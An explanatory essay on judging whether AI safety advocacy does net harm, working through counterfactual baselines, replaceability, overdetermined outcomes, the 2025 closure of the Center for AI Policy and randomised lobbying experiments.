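# How to judge whether AI safety advocacy does more harm than good

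## What it means to say that an advocacy effort did net harm

AI safety advocacy tries to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Advocates publish warnings, sign open letters, help to draft bills and lobby for limits on chip exports, and a few have started AI companies that promised to be more careful than their rivals. They worry about dangers ranging from criminal misuse to AI systems that escape human control and kill everyone. Critics, some of whom share those fears, argue that part of this work has left the world worse off than if it had never been done. That claim is hard to check because nobody can observe the world in which a campaign did not happen, and because people usually state it too vaguely to test.

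Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is making the technology less transparent and more consolidated. Petti wrote that would-be regulators want to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly, and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of both its understanding of AI and the tools to defend against harmful uses. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* predicted more narrowly that safety advocates were about to change the policy debate for the worse by building a popular movement. Katja Grace took nearly the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), calling the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of regulating too little. These writers may disagree about facts, but it is hard to tell until each of them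 says which outcomes they are comparing.

### What has to be fixed first

Whether advocacy did net harm depends on whose actions are counted. Petti's "movement" includes campaigners, regulators and the heads of AI companies. A single open letter could have done net good even if everything those people did over a decade did net harm, or the reverse.

A podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, shows how the actor can grow in the middle of an argument. The host asked what would happen if Anthropic alone, the AI company where Karnofsky works, dropped out of the race. Karnofsky answered, then moved to a bigger case in which everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stays away from AI companies. Even then he expected only a slight slowdown, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent, and he thought the result would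 be bad on net. Someone could accept that about one company and doubt it about the whole group. (Karnofsky also has a large financial stake in the answer, since his wife co-founded Anthropic.)

Whether an effort did net harm also depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. "Without the effort" could mean no campaign at all, a milder campaign, or the same money spent on research. Medicine has the same problem. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures the harm of an action against a chosen default action. The natural default is a placebo for a drug, and standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient who dies because a diagnostic AI missed an operable tumour. The family compares this with the care of a human doctor, who would probably have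 found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under the policy of using it. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient, because they choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it traces the disagreement to this choice.

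The period over which an effort is judged matters because its harms and benefits arrive at different times. A law may have no visible effect for years, and resentment among its opponents from the fight over it may last longer than the law.

A judgment of net harm also depends on the outcome and the values used to score it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment about AI. Sacks sees that sentiment as damage, while a campaigner who wants public pressure on AI companies sees it as the goal, and no poll can settle which of them is right. Grace's argument also contains a value judgment. She expects that badly aimed regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, and she considers the stakes of that as small as those of overregulation.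 A reader who expects AI to cure diseases soon would count each year of delay as a heavy loss.

With those things settled, "net-negative" means that the effort left things worse overall than the stated baseline, after adding up benefits and harms. An effort can therefore do harm without being net-negative. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, which is 30 percentage points better than no treatment. But out of every 100 patients, the first treatment saves 30 and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would have recovered untreated. The second treatment does harm, but its net effect is still positive. Similarly, a critic who finds real victims of an AI law has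 shown that the law did harm, but not that it did net harm.

### The chain from campaign to risk

Advocacy almost always acts on a danger indirectly. It has to change policy, the policy has to change what developers do, and those changes have to lower the risk.

An older case shows a working causal chain. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post by a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, describes how two American foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The task force briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in 1991. The senators got a law through Congress the same year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. According to a footnote, however, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place. The foundations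 may therefore have been partly replaceable, meaning that others would have produced some of the same effect without them.

Advocacy can have side effects at every step between the campaign and its intended benefit. The campaign itself can harden opinion or provoke opponents, whether or not any bill passes. A law can give an advantage to companies big enough to comply with it. Developers may respond to a rule by publishing less, or by doing something that looks careful and isn't. Some of these harms require only the first step, while the intended benefit also depends on every later step succeeding.

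Public health researchers can use a "dark logic model" to chart how a programme could do harm, just as an ordinary logic model charts how it is supposed to work. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial of volunteer alcohol health champions, describes how the trial team made one. The team listed possible harms in advance and tested each by asking how local agencies might interact in unplanned ways, by looking at similar programmes, or by consulting people who knew the area. The team noted that few public health evaluations look for unintended harms at all.

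*Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* (2025) distinguishes paradoxical effects, in which a programme worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, from adverse side effects, in which it worsens something else. Its example of a paradoxical effect is a British school improvement programme after which pupils made less progress in reading. If warnings about AI raise the risk from AI, that effect is paradoxical, and advocates should count it as a failure by their own standard. If the warnings lower the risk but leave the market with fewer competitors, that is a side effect, and advocates may reasonably say the lower risk justifies it.

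Critics have proposed six main routes to harm:

- Bad regulation: a law could raise the danger, for example by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards, a possibility Open Philanthropy raised about tighter rules in the United States and Europe.
- Polarisation: activists can tie the cause to one political camp, and then the other camp opposes it on principle.
- Faster AI development: according to Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued in 2021 that talk of AI risk had drawn very talented people into building AI while doing little to make it safer.
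- Great-power rivalry: a government that hears how powerful AI could become may decide that it had better build it first.
- Concentrated power: controls meant to keep AI out of dangerous hands can leave it in very few hands, which is Petti's main complaint.
- False reassurance: weak or misleading safety work can make companies look careful and the public relax.

All of these routes to harm are plausible, but pointing to one doesn't establish net harm, because almost any policy strong enough to matter will do some harm through at least one of them. *My simple argument for AI policy action* makes this point against people who ask for "surgical" regulation. It argues that policy is "much more of a machete than a scalpel" and that rules that reduce the risk will very likely have costs as well. Whether an effort did net harm therefore depends on how large the harms are compared with the benefits.

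### An example with numbers

Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a law passes by 5 percentage points, and also raises the chance of organised opposition by 10 points. If the law would do 2 units of good, the campaign's expected benefit is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. If the opposition would do 1.5 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the campaign's net effect is −0.05. If the opposition would do only 0.5 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.05 and the net effect is +0.05. The campaign breaks even if the opposition would do 1 unit of harm. Two people could therefore agree about the value of the law and both probabilities but disagree about whether the campaign helped, because one thinks organised opponents are a nuisance and the other thinks they will block every AI bill for ten years.

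In this example, a milder campaign that could have run instead would have raised the chance of the law by 4 points and the chance of opposition by 2.

| Cost of the opposition | Loud campaign vs. none | Milder campaign vs. none | Loud campaign vs. milder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1.5 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

In the top row, the loud campaign did good compared with silence but harm compared with the campaign its organisers could have run instead. A newspaper columnist who writes that the campaign "backfired" could be making either comparison.

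The weight given to harm can also change the verdict. Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker count harms more heavily than equal benefits, as many doctors do. In the top row, the loud campaign's +0.05 is a benefit of 0.10 minus a harm of 0.05, provided that the law and the opposition never arise together. The total falls to zero if harm counts double and becomes negative if it counts triple, even though every prediction about the world stays the same.

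### Judging the decision and judging the result

The totals above are expected values, which the campaign's organisers could in principle have worked out beforehand. Only one of the possible outcomes then occurs. Richens and colleagues distinguish between how much harm we should expect from an action before taking it and how much harm it caused, given what followed.

Open Philanthropy's post compares two $1 million grants. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so its expected value is 40. The second has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, a 40% chance of doing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 20. Because that is still positive, a funder with no better use for the money would be right to make the second grant. If the grant then does harm, it is correct to call it net-negative,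 but the decision to make it may still have been right.

If a campaign ends in disaster, that is weak evidence that funding it was a bad decision. Suppose a critic had put the chance of disaster at 60% beforehand and the funder had put it at 20%. The disaster then favours the critic's estimate by three to one, which should move an undecided observer towards the critic but is far from proof. People are at least as tempted to make the opposite error and see good judgment in a reckless campaign that happened to turn out well. Funders who pay only for results will therefore get more reckless campaigns.

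Judging organisers by what they knew at the time shouldn't excuse them for failing to investigate. If they never asked who might fight back, their ignorance is not a defence. Hindsight also helps less than it seems to, because judging net harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the campaign, and we can observe only the first.

### Difference, cause and share

People who argue about whether advocates "did" some harm are often answering different questions. One is what difference the advocates made, which means comparing the world with them to the world without them. Another is whether they were a cause of what happened. The third is how much of the credit or blame belongs to them when others also contributed.

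The first two differ in an example from Beckers and colleagues. A military drone bombs a refugee camp that it has misidentified as a rebel base. The real rebels, who were next door, were about to kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing made no difference to whether they lived. Yet the bomb killed them, as almost everyone would agree. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use correctly counts the bombing as a cause, because it holds some facts fixed as they actually were. The rebels never actually attacked, and if that fact is held fixed and the bomb is removed, the refugees live.

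Suppose a law does 6 units of harm and passed only because two groups both lobbied for it. If either group had stayed out, the law would have failed, so each made a difference of 6. Those differences add up to 12, twice the harm the law did. We therefore can't work out each group's share of the harm from the difference it made, or from the fact that both groups were causes.

Whether advocacy caused a harm, whether it made a difference, and who is to blame are separate questions. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of online attacks on people who warn about AI, which followed a viral resignation, and argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting it. A critic of AI safety advocacy might count that backlash as a harm. If the resignation set it off, the resignation was a cause. But if the same groups would have mounted the same attack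 a few months later over something else, the resignation mostly changed the date. And if those groups chose to pay for the attack, they presumably bear a good part of the blame. A funder deciding whether to support more public warnings mainly needs to know what difference the warnings would make.

### When nobody can supply the numbers

The campaign example assumed that somebody could estimate the chances of the law and of opposition, and how good or bad each would be, but often nobody can. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the parts of a system affect one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. A bet on a die is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone accepts the odds and the prize.

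AI policy can fail on all of these counts together. Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not know whether speeding up AI in general would help, perhaps because faster growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed shares, or would hurt by leaving less time to work out how to manage the technology. That is a dispute about how the world works, and better polling won't resolve it. The foundation called its predicament "sign uncertainty", meaning that it could not tell whether reaching a goal would be good or bad for society in the long run, and it often declined to pursue such goals for that reason. (Some consequences nobody has even thought of, which is a further difficulty.)

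Still, Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it, later said in *lukeprog's quick takes* that those who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case loudly and repeatedly, because lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He added that argument can achieve only so much while the evidence is this unclear.

Deep uncertainty also leaves some comparisons possible. Suppose all anyone can say about the opposition in the campaign example is that it would do between 0.5 and 1.5 units of harm. Then the loud campaign's total compared with silence lies between −0.05 and +0.05, and nobody can defend the probabilities needed to average over that range. But the loud campaign does worse than the milder one at every level of harm from 0.5 to 1.5, since it would do better only if the opposition did less than 0.25 units of harm.

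## Comparing the world with and without the actor

The most direct way to judge an advocacy effort is to estimate how good the world is with it and subtract how good the world would have been without it:

impact = V(world with the actor) − V(world without the actor)

Here V is the value of everything that happens over the chosen period, including both benefits and harms. The second world is the counterfactual, what would have happened if nobody had made the effort.

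The philosopher William MacAskill defends this measure in the book *Doing Good Better*. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes a passage that says "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done," then criticises it. The best argument for the measure is that a decision can't change anything that the two worlds have in common. If a bill will pass whether or not a group lobbies for it, the bill's benefits appear in both worlds and cancel out. The group should spend its money on something that depends on its choice.

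Other ways of counting a person's impact can lead people to let others die. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people are ready to stand on a platform, which will raise a lift and save all the miners. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the rescuers share credit equally, the fifth gets credit for twenty lives by joining and only ten by going elsewhere. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, ten people die who could have been saved.

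Parfit then changes the numbers. The rescue still needs four people, but now only four are available, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. If that person leaves, all hundred miners die, so joining the rescue is better, even though an equal share of the miners is only 25 lives. Comparing the outcomes with and without the person gives the right answer in both cases, because joining saves no additional miners in the first case and a hundred in the second.

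Parfit admitted that this changes the ordinary meaning of "benefit". In this sense, a doctor who saves a patient's life has not benefited the patient if someone else would certainly have saved it. Parfit thought this was the right sense for deciding what to do, because the doctor could have saved another patient's arm instead.

### Replaceability and displacement

The foundations behind the Nunn and Lugar briefing may have been partly replaceable, as are many people in useful jobs. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could take a charity job and save ten lives a week. Many people want such jobs, and if the person who would otherwise get this one would save nine lives a week, Sophie saves only one additional life a week by taking it. Such partial replacement is probably the most common kind, since a substitute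 is rarely either equally good or useless.

Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, however, that each replacement sets off another. The person who would have taken Sophie's job does something else instead, perhaps filling a post that a third person would have had, and so on. A full comparison has to include what everyone in this chain does differently, not just the first substitute.

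A donor who pays for a campaign may likewise free another donor to pay for something else. The real effect of the gift is then whatever the second donor funds instead, which may be excellent or worthless. A new organisation can also draw officials' attention and staff away from older ones, and the world without it includes what the older ones would have achieved with both.

People can easily overdo this reasoning. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of replaceability, but gave it less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It warned that anyone who claims to have little impact because of replaceability needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. It also thought that people who suit a job well are probably hard to replace. Whether someone else would have done the work is a factual question,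 and people often assume the answer is yes without checking who that person would be.

### Bringing things forward

Advocates often bring about a change sooner than it would otherwise have happened. Suppose a law does 5 units of good a year, and a campaign gets it passed two years early. In the twenty years after it passes, the law does 100 units of good. Without the campaign, it would have been in force for eighteen of those years and done 90, so the campaign's impact is 10 units. Crediting the campaign with all 100 would overstate its impact tenfold.

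Passing a law early can also do harm. Suppose legislators who waited two years would have written a better law, worth 6 units a year. The world without the campaign would then have had 18 × 6 = 108 units of good, and the campaign's impact would be 100 − 108 = −8, assuming nobody improves the first law. The later law would need to be better by only slightly more than half a unit a year to cancel the gain from acting early.

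The same comparison applies to harms. A campaign that only brings a backlash forward by six months is responsible for those six months of backlash, plus whatever the early start made worse.

### How replaceability can change the sign

Replaceability can turn an actor's positive impact into a negative one, as well as make it smaller, because without the actor, others may be more likely to produce the benefit than the harm.

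Suppose an organisation produces a benefit B and a harm H. Without it, others would have produced the same benefit with probability r and the same harm with probability s. The expected value of the world without it is therefore rB − sH, and subtracting that from B − H gives:

impact = (1 − r)B − (1 − s)H

Let B be 10 and H be 6, so that the organisation's direct effects add up to +4.

| Chance others produce the benefit (r) | Chance others produce the harm (s) | Benefit added | Harm added | Impact |
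| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 8 | 1.8 | +6.2 |

When r and s are equal, the impact is (1 − r)(B − H), which has the same sign as B − H but is closer to zero. If replacement is certain, the impact is zero. In the third row, the organisation's impact is negative even though the total good it did exceeds the total harm. With s at 0.2, this happens whenever r exceeds 0.52.

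Something like the third row could easily occur in politics. If a dozen groups want a bill, it will probably find a champion even without one of them. But that one group might annoy a committee chair so much that the chair refuses to hear about the subject again, and perhaps no other group would have made that mistake.

Conversely, someone can do a harmful job without making things worse if their replacement would have done at least as much harm. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save the lives of 1,200 Jews. Someone else would have run the factories if he hadn't, and Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than that person would have. This argument is easy to abuse, because almost anyone doing something harmful can say that someone worse would have done it instead, as some people who work at AI companies do,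 so a high value of s needs as much evidence as a high value of r.

The formula also leaves out Todd's chain. If others were ready to produce the benefit, the organisation's presence frees them to do something else. In the third row, the chance that such people exist is 0.7, and the organisation's impact becomes positive again if their other work does more than about 2.6 units of good. Anyone who argues that an advocacy group was replaceable therefore also has to consider what the would-be replacements did instead.

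### When no member of a group makes a difference

Suppose six organisations lobby for a law, and any five would have been enough. If any one of them had stayed out, the law would still have passed, so each has an impact of zero. Yet if all six had stayed out, there would have been no law. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were necessary.

In Parfit's version, two murderers shoot their victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither murderer made any difference to whether the victim died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. In 1984 Parfit kept the with-and-without definition of harm and added the principle that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

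That principle needs a rule for who belongs to the set. Parfit chose the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", Fred Astaire would be one of the murderers, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. Even this definition doesn't identify a single group when five people stand on the miners' platform and four would be enough. The miners die if any two of the five leave, so ten different pairs qualify as the smallest group. Parfit therefore added that someone who believes a group is already too large has no moral reason to join it. By that reasoning, a seventh organisation that knows the law will pass should work on something else.

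Very small effects may still matter. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No torturer makes a difference that any victim could notice, but the victims end up in agony. Parfit was inclined to think that each torturer does real harm, spread across the victims. A small chance of a large effect can matter too. Parfit took one estimate that a vote in a large, closely contested American state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election. With two hundred million Americans affected, the expected benefit of that vote was twice the average benefit each would get if the better candidate won. A campaigner who says "my one article can't have mattered" may be ignoring a small or unlikely effect, which could be good or bad.

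Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups, writing in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He now thought we should judge the difference that each person had reason to expect to make. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was ending a life, which is enough to make his act wrong. If they had agreed to shoot together, each made a difference by agreeing, because neither would have gone ahead without the other. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment deals with tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's sets of acts do. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Ben Eggleston's objection to the original argument, which is that Parfit had to treat mere participation as morally important even though his reasons for rejecting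 shares of credit rule this out.

Parfit's later view seems right about decisions. A donor considering a sixth organisation needs to know what it would add, given how likely the other five are to succeed. But someone asking whether AI safety advocacy as a whole did net harm is judging the group, and has to imagine the world without all six. It is quite possible that the group had a large impact even though removing any one organisation would have changed nothing.

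The measure has a further problem when everyone uses it at once. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* gives a hypothetical example in which three teams are trying to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If each team's funder counts only its own 12.5%, all three may decide that the project isn't worth the money, and no vaccine will be made. A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead, and that each team's chance of being decisive is higher if the others are hesitating too. The commenter added that funders who want the same thing can talk to each other.

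The same reader suggested a case in which success is worth 8 and each team costs 2. The first team then has an expected net value of 8 × 0.5 − 2 = 2. A second team adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, worth exactly what it costs. A third adds 12.5 points, worth 1, and still costs 2, so its impact is −1. All three together have a net value of +1. An effort can thus be worthwhile as a whole and still include a member that makes things worse, with nobody behaving badly. (The post itself preferred the Shapley value, which averages an actor's contribution over every order in which the actors could have joined.)

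### When the average is a poor guide

Estimating what one more organisation would add is hard, and one shortcut is to look at what the earlier ones achieved on average. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) call this shortcut "myopic marginalism" and criticise charity evaluators in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for relying on it. An evaluator who uses it divides a programme's past benefits by its costs, or compares the latest rise in benefits with the latest rise in costs, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as well. That is reasonable for mosquito nets, because one more net protects about as many people as the one before.

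Judging further effort by past returns fails when benefits are "lumpy", meaning that they arrive only once enough people contribute. Côté and Steuwer describe a farmer who can't move a rock alone but could with help. She would be foolish to conclude from the first worker's failure that a second worker would be useless. Their historical example is footbinding in China. Families that gave up the practice while everyone else continued damaged their daughters' chances of marriage. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the thousand-year-old custom ended within a generation. Past returns would have made attempts to end footbinding look like failures until shortly before they succeeded.

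Passing a law also depends on reaching a threshold. Suppose a law is worth 100 units, and twenty groups might push for it. If the number needed to pass it is equally likely to be anything from one to twenty, each new group has a 5% chance of being decisive, so each adds an expected 5 units, the same as the average for all twenty. But if the number needed is equally likely to be nine, ten, eleven or twelve, the tenth group to join adds an expected 25 units, while the fifth and the fifteenth add nothing, and the average is still 5. Opposition may have a threshold too. Industry might ignore nine campaigns and then fund its own lobby in response to the tenth, so a harmless record is not much evidence that the next campaign will be harmless.

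Côté and Steuwer reject the objection that donors should stick to proven programmes, because a test that can't detect lumpy benefits can't show that lumpy programmes are worse. They accept that a donor may reasonably prefer well-measured benefits, but deny that reason requires this. They also point out that "safe" aid can displace other effort, since a government may stop providing a service once charities provide it.

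Their objection is to a way of estimating the terms of the with-and-without formula, not to the formula itself. Anyone who can put probabilities on the threshold can still work out an expected difference, as in the example above. Often nobody can, and Côté and Steuwer conclude that comparisons between charities will then be incomplete. They think even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others, and they would check whether an organisation is well run, meets its own goals and has a plausible way to get what it wants. These checks are sensible, but a well-run organisation can still push for a bad law.

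### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, closed in 2025. Its founders had announced in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* that they would tell policymakers openly that they were making their proposals because of the risk of extinction. The group wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, and its staff counted more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years.

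Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), wrote that the group could not get funding from its traditional donors and would have to shut unless money arrived within 30 days. He predicted that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. According to CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the staff spent part of their last normal week finishing an estimate of what their model legislation would cost. A former employee later also attributed the closure to hiring too quickly, staff disagreements about strategy, the early departure of two founding members, and the very high bar donors set for advocacy. On whether CAIP had made a difference, this employee's most direct answer was that nobody really knew.

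Other groups were already lobbying Congress about AI safety, and the field grew quickly after CAIP closed. In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action began a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October political committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money. In November the research institute GovAI (2026) announced a permanent Washington office and planned to expand its American policy team from five people to dozens. These organisations took up the general work of getting politicians to care about AI. CAIP's more specific work may have gone undone for longer, since no other advocacy group seemed to be drafting laws as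 ambitious when the former employee wrote.

The field's growth after CAIP closed fits three explanations about equally well. CAIP may have been replaceable, its hundreds of meetings may have helped the groups that followed, or it may have hindered them. We would expect about this much growth in all three cases, especially in an election year when, as Hashim and Irwin noted, voters wanted AI regulation. Green-Lowe's prediction is just as hard to check, because later advocates could have done well and still have had a harder time than they would have had with CAIP around.

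The world after an organisation closes in 2025 also differs from the world in which it never opened. Congressional staffers remember what they heard, former employees take their contacts to new jobs, and CAIP left a package of internal documents for any successor. If CAIP's effects lasted, good or bad, little would change when it closed, even if it had mattered a great deal. And donors didn't choose at random which group to stop funding. If they dropped CAIP partly because they thought others could do the work better, its closure is weak evidence of what would happen if a stronger group disappeared.

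CAIP's achievements are easier to investigate than its disappearance. According to the former employee, three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, and one edit widened the powers of a safety office. Someone could ask those offices whether anyone else had suggested the same changes, which would give a rough value for r. Estimating s would be harder, because a staffer who lost interest in the subject because of CAIP might never have said so.

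## How evaluators estimate what would have happened

The with-and-without formula includes an outcome that nobody can observe, and watching what happened after CAIP closed provided little evidence about it. Evaluators therefore estimate it from similar people whom the campaign didn't reach, similar places, the same place at an earlier date, or clues about how a particular decision was made. Each approach relies on an assumption that political campaigns often violate.

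### Random assignment

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without lobbying is to choose at random which legislators are lobbied. An evaluator draws names from a list of legislators, has advocates lobby only those legislators, and compares them with the rest. Because the choice was random, any other differences between the groups, such as party or ideology, should be due to luck. The legislators who weren't lobbied therefore show roughly what the others would have done without the lobbying.

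In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a bill requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 phone calls from constituents over two weeks, or none. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. On the final vote, legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none. The experiment did not detect a larger effect from 65 calls than from 22. Bergan cautioned that the effect would presumably be smaller on more publicised and polarising issues, and AI laws now attract far more attention than this bill did.

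Two years later the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the emails called them "donors" when writing to a randomly chosen third of the offices and "constituents" when writing to the rest. Kalla and Broockman report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that those called donors got to see the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices (8 of 64), and those called constituents in 2.4% (3 of 127). Chance would rarely produce so large a ratio, but it rests on few meetings. The word "donors" didn't make offices more willing to hold a meeting of some kind. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez later ran an experiment using public records requests to American municipalities, and found no evidence that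 donors get better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*).

Professional lobbying has been less effective in experiments than constituents' calls. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who advocated for other veterans briefed legislators in person on randomly chosen bills. In the second and third, a college's lobbyist asked every legislator in the study to tweet support for two budget items, but sent a page of research only to those in the treatment group. In the fourth, the president of a trade association emailed half the legislators about student aid and did not contact the rest.

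| Experiment | Who took part | Outcome measured | With the treatment | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergan and Cole | Michigan legislators | Vote on final passage | About 12 points higher | |
| Kalla and Broockman | 191 congressional offices | Meeting with member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Camp and colleagues, first | 81 state legislators | Cosponsoring a bill | 13.5% | 16.3% |
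| Second | 210 state legislators | Tweeting support | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Third | 206 state legislators | Tweeting support | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Fourth | 196 state legislators | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

None of the four differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the estimate after adjusting for which bills went to whom is −1.2 points (standard error 2.1), so a gain of two or three points remains possible. The fourth experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect, because nobody in either group tweeted.

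The first experiment also had a legislative staffer give the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can persuade legislators when it comes from a source they trust. That may be right, but the staffer happened to get two bills that were already popular, and adjusting for this cuts the staffer's effect to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect.

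### Why these experiments can't give the sign

Votes, meetings, cosponsorships and tweets are early steps between a campaign and any change in risk. The Michigan experiment shows that calls won votes, but not whether the law reduced bullying. In the CREDO experiment, only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say their results reveal little about legislative outcomes.

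Following the legislators for longer wouldn't solve this. Once a law passes, it applies both in the districts whose legislators got calls and in those whose legislators didn't. Both groups share whatever good or harm it does, so the difference between them doesn't measure it. Measuring the law's effect would require a lottery that assigns laws to whole states, which is impossible for an act of Congress.

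Comparing legislators who were called with those who weren't can also miss a backlash that affects both groups. Suppose 60% of legislators would support a bill if nobody campaigned for it. A campaign's calls raise support by 12 points among the legislators who receive them, but the campaign also alarms an industry group, whose lobbying lowers support by 15 points among all legislators. Support ends up at 57% among legislators who got calls and 45% among the rest. The evaluator correctly reports that calls raised support by 12 points compared with no calls, even though the campaign as a whole lowered support in both groups.

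The industry group's lobbying is an example of a spillover, which occurs when the treatment of one person or place affects another (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*). Conversations between legislators can also cause spillovers. If legislators who got calls persuade some who didn't, the gap between the groups shrinks and the calls look less effective than they were. These spillovers are hard to measure. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2017) corrected an earlier finding that such conversations had nearly doubled the effect of giving New Mexico legislators polling data from their districts. A coding error had undermined that finding.

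Experiments on votes may also measure lobbying at the wrong stage. Camp and colleagues lobbied on bills whose content was largely settled, and suggest that lobbyists may have more influence over what gets drafted or which bills come up at all. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, found some support for this in records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying didn't appear to change how committee members voted, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, especially when the lobbyists opposed a bill. The data aren't experimental, so part of the pattern may arise because groups choose which bills to lobby on. Lerner (2020) reviewed research on the US Congress in *Informational Lobbying* and was 70% confident that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it. If that is right, a campaign that provokes equal spending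 by its opponents will tend to set back its own cause.

### Impressive records and the choice of fights

Outside experiments, advocates decide where to spend their money, and this can make a useless strategy look excellent. After the elections of November 2026, a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. That is a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, it won 74 out of 74. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18. (White's tally covers 92 races, so the two counts differ slightly.)

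The 92% therefore mostly measures Fairshake's ability to pick likely winners, which anyone can do by reading election forecasts. Even the 10 wins out of 18 don't show what the money did, because we don't know how many of those races the same candidates would have won without it. If each candidate had a 50% chance of winning and the money changed nothing, Fairshake's candidates would still win between 5 and 13 of the 18 races about 97% of the time.

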